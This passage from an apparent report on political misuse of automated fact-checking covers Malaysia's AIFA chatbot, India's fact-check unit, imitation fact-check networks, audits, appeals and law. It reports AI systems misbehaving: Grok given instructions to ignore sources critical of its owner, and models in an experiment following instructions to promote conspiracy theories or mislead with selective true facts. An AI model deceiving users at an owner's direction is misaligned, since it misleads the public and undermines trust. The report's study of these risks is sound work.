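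### From a verdict to removal or prosecution

Malaysia has gone further in automating the verdict. In January 2025, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission launched AIFA, a chatbot that answers questions about doubtful claims on WhatsApp in Malay, English, Chinese and Tamil. The commission also runs the fact-checking website Sebenarnya, asks platforms to remove posts, and investigates people for what they publish online. The same agency can therefore judge a claim and act against the person who made it. People who know this may hesitate to ask the chatbot about a rumour that embarrasses the government.

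There seems to be no public evidence that a verdict from AIFA, or from any other automated system, has led directly to a prosecution. But one of the 100 papers coded by Schlichtkrull and colleagues did propose such a use, lie detection for the police or the courts.

There is better evidence that official verdicts have led to requests for removal. The Indian government told Parliament that it had promptly sent platforms links its fact-check unit had examined, "for appropriate action". The links concerned Operation Sindoor, India's military strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, eight months after the Bombay ruling. A platform that depends on the government's goodwill may treat such a referral as an order, even though it isn't one.

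These cases support Yajima and colleagues on one narrow point, which is that in the documented examples of censorship, officials decided what to censor and software applied their decisions to many posts. The cases don't justify leaving censorship off a list of risks, because the matching software that saves fact-checkers hours can also enforce a ban. Once a platform has connected matching to removal, the government can censor far more posts without employing more censors. Replacing the officials' judgement with a model's would remove the last step at which someone might refuse to censor.

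### Organisations that imitate fact-checkers

A government can also set up an organisation that looks independent. In 2025 Russia launched the Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main association. Its founders include the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog, a Russian non-profit that the United States sanctioned in 2024 for its part in disinformation campaigns.

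Russian outlets had used the format before. In March 2022, ProPublica and researchers at Clemson University described videos that claimed to debunk Ukrainian fakes about the war. The researchers found no sign that most of these fakes had circulated before the videos appeared. Viewers would conclude that Ukraine was faking footage, and might then doubt real footage too.

Fake fact-checks are a particular problem for automated systems because those systems often give fact-checks extra weight. Anyone can add ClaimReview tags to a page, so a search that accepts every tagged page would treat an invented debunking as professional work. The operator should keep a list of accepted fact-checking organisations and publish the reasons for including each one. However, an owner who wanted more favourable verdicts could remove a critical organisation from the list without changing the model.

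### Grok and its owner

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how a private owner can change a system's answers. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had made the change without approval, and reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's instructions.

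Two months later, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports this and a similar finding by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, and treats the behaviour as proof of deliberate control. Willison found no instruction to consult Musk, and guessed that Grok gave weight to Musk's opinion because he owned its maker, xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed Grok's instructions to discourage such searches. Willison had asked for an opinion, so the episode doesn't show that Grok consulted Musk's posts when checking facts.

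Musk, Grok's owner, gave a clearer sign of his intentions the same month, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed instructions for Grok to be "maximally based" (slang for being defiantly true to oneself), to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, and to imitate the tone of the users it answered. A user then complained that the latest Grok accepted three statements, including that human activity drives climate change. Techdirt notes that all three were accurate. Musk replied that he was trying to make Grok less "woke", but that his adjustments easily pushed it to the opposite extreme.

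His difficulty suggests that instructions give an owner only crude control over a model's factual verdicts. Grok's verdicts on X also suggest this, since they went against Republicans' posts more often than Democrats', as Perplexity's did. This offers some reassurance about the average verdict but little about the few subjects an owner cares about most, and an owner can also retrain the model. The Grok case fits Warren and colleagues' warning about subversion well, because a single change to the instructions altered the answers for every user at once, whereas an owner who wanted the same from a newsroom would have to persuade its staff.

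### A chatbot instructed to mislead

Costello and colleagues measured how much an owner could change people's beliefs if the model followed the owner's instructions. In their four experiments, people rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software classified about 91% of the theories as false.

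| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the difference between the two directions was small enough to be due to chance. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards also made little difference, because the standard version followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

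Telling the model to be accurate cut its power to promote a theory by about two thirds and left its power to refute one almost unchanged. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model tried to defend the theory with facts but ended up arguing against it. The model could still mislead people with true statements, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A system's owner could do the same with the employment minister's claim, through an answer that gave only the two unemployment figures and so contained nothing false.

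Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted when it was told to promote the theory and allowed to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A model's maker can therefore build in some protection against misuse by the organisations that use the model. This doesn't protect anyone from the maker, who could train the resistance away, and an organisation that wants a model that will comply can choose another supplier.

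The experiment probably overstates what a fact-checking label could do. Participants had a whole conversation about a subject on which they had no firm view, whereas a verdict under a post is much shorter. They were also more cautious in public than in private. The share who said they would post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the model had argued against it, but rose by at most 8.8 points after the model had argued for it, a rise that could be due to chance.

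In the first experiment, correcting the false claims afterwards lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below the starting level. But the researchers arranged that correction, and an owner who had misled people on purpose would not. Someone else would have to do it, usually without knowing which users had seen the false answers. Users might not complain either, since participants considered the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. In the experiments by He and colleagues, even openly slanted chatbots changed the minds of people on the other side.

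### Publishing sources and instructions

The simplest safeguard is to publish the system's instructions, a dated record of every change to them, and the list of sources the system prefers or excludes. Outsiders could then have seen the February instruction about Musk and Trump as soon as it took effect, without having to prompt the chatbot to reveal it.

Grok also shows the limits of publishing a system's instructions. No published instruction told it to look up Musk's posts, because that behaviour came from the model. Published instructions don't show how a model was trained, and outsiders can't easily confirm that they are the ones in use. An innocent instruction such as "use only accurate information" also permits selective answers. Publishing also helps attackers, who can design pages to suit the listed sources. That risk is usually worth accepting for a system that gives verdicts to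 the public, because planted pages leave traces that others can find, while a hidden instruction from the owner may leave none.

Those who run the system should also publish the evidence for each verdict, so that readers can notice if it always cites a government ministry when checking claims about that ministry.

### Audits that test the owner's interests

An outside audit of average accuracy would probably miss an owner's interference. Suppose a system is right about 90% of claims of every kind, and 2% of the claims it receives are true criticisms of the government. The owner then has it reject all of those. Its accuracy becomes

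0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0 = 88.2%

An auditor who checked 500 random claims would have a margin of error of about three points, too wide to detect the fall. The sample would include only about ten of the affected claims. If the auditor instead tested 50 true criticisms of the government, a system that had not been tampered with would get about 45 right, and this one would get none. Even if the owner suppressed only half of them, it would get only about 22 right.

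Auditors should test the system on claims about its owner and the owner's allies and rivals. They can also submit the same claim and documents twice, with the parties' names swapped the second time, and see whether the verdict changes. They need to use ordinary accounts and give no warning, since an owner who recognises an auditor can make the system answer that auditor honestly.

The auditor also needs the complete list of requests when a body chooses which claims to check, as India's unit does. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the body ignored the 40 true claims in the earlier example.

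An auditor whom the owner pays has a reason to be lenient. Similarly, Yajima and colleagues mention that competing companies may overstate the quality of their systems. Independent researchers avoid this conflict of interest but depend on access to data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access that European law requires.

### Appeals, and separating verdicts from removal

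People can appeal only if they know something has happened to their post. India's rules don't require anyone to tell them, but in October 2026 a High Court held that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice (Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026)). Meta's notices to Congress workers mentioned an automated system and legal requirements but, according to the petition, disclosed no order or reason, which leaves the user with nothing to dispute.

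Even a fair appeals process corrects only a small share of the mistakes. Take the 54,400 wrongly blocked items from the earlier example, and suppose that everyone gets a notice, 10% appeal, and reviewers restore 80% of the posts they look at:

54,400 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 4,352

The other 92% stay blocked. A platform could do much better if, when one appeal succeeds, its matching software restored every identical copy that it blocked because of the same order.

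Separating verdicts from removal limits the damage before anyone has to appeal. The fact-checking system would be unable to delete a post or reduce its reach. Removal would need its own legal ground, such as fraud or incitement, and a person responsible for the decision. A wrong verdict would then leave the post online, where others could dispute it. Proposals for automated moderation often tie removal to the verdict instead. Only four of the 100 papers coded by Schlichtkrull and colleagues concerned automated moderation, but half of the accounts of it proposed deleting whatever the software classified as false.

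Schlichtkrull and colleagues also doubt that removal works. Removal can push the same message onto other platforms, and trying to hide something can make more people look for it. Separation means that a dangerous falsehood, such as a fake evacuation order during a flood, stays up while someone decides whether to remove it. An operator could allow a short suspension that ends automatically unless a person renews it. Formal separation also fails when the same ministry controls both sides, or when officials forward their verdicts to platforms.

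### Codes and legal duties

The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles is the most widely used test of whether a fact-checker is genuine. Signatories promise to be nonpartisan and fair, to disclose their sources, funding and methods, and to correct mistakes openly. Outside assessors examine their work before the network accepts or renews them. The code excludes organisations if a state or party controls their editorial work, which rules out government fact-checking units such as India's.

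Certification works less well for software. The network assesses organisations, so readers learn little from membership about a chatbot that a member has licensed from an AI company. The main penalty is expulsion, which used to cost members money because Meta made certification a condition of its payments, but it matters less as those payments shrink. Imitators can also write their own code, and few readers will compare the two.

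The law also binds owners who would refuse to sign a voluntary code. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone. The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is due to require disclosure when AI has generated a text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A fully automated verdict would normally need the disclosure, while a newsroom that reviews its drafts would not. Neither law requires owners to disclose that they have instructed the model to spare particular politicians.

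Laws can also push owners towards misuse. Under India's rules, a platform puts its legal protection at risk if it misses one copy of a banned post, but mostly risks a complaint if it blocks a harmless post such as a wedding invitation. *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that the same package of rules that hurries platforms into removing posts also requires clear labels on AI content, which inform readers.

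In India, the courts have so far provided the best protection. In 2015, the Supreme Court upheld an older blocking law because it limited the grounds for blocking, required written reasons and gave the people affected a chance to be heard. The petitioners in Delhi argue that automatic matching bypasses those safeguards, and the legal news site LiveLaw has brought a similar challenge after losing videos about Supreme Court hearings. The Delhi High Court returns to the Congress case on 18 January 2027, when Meta's software will have been blocking copies for almost eleven months.
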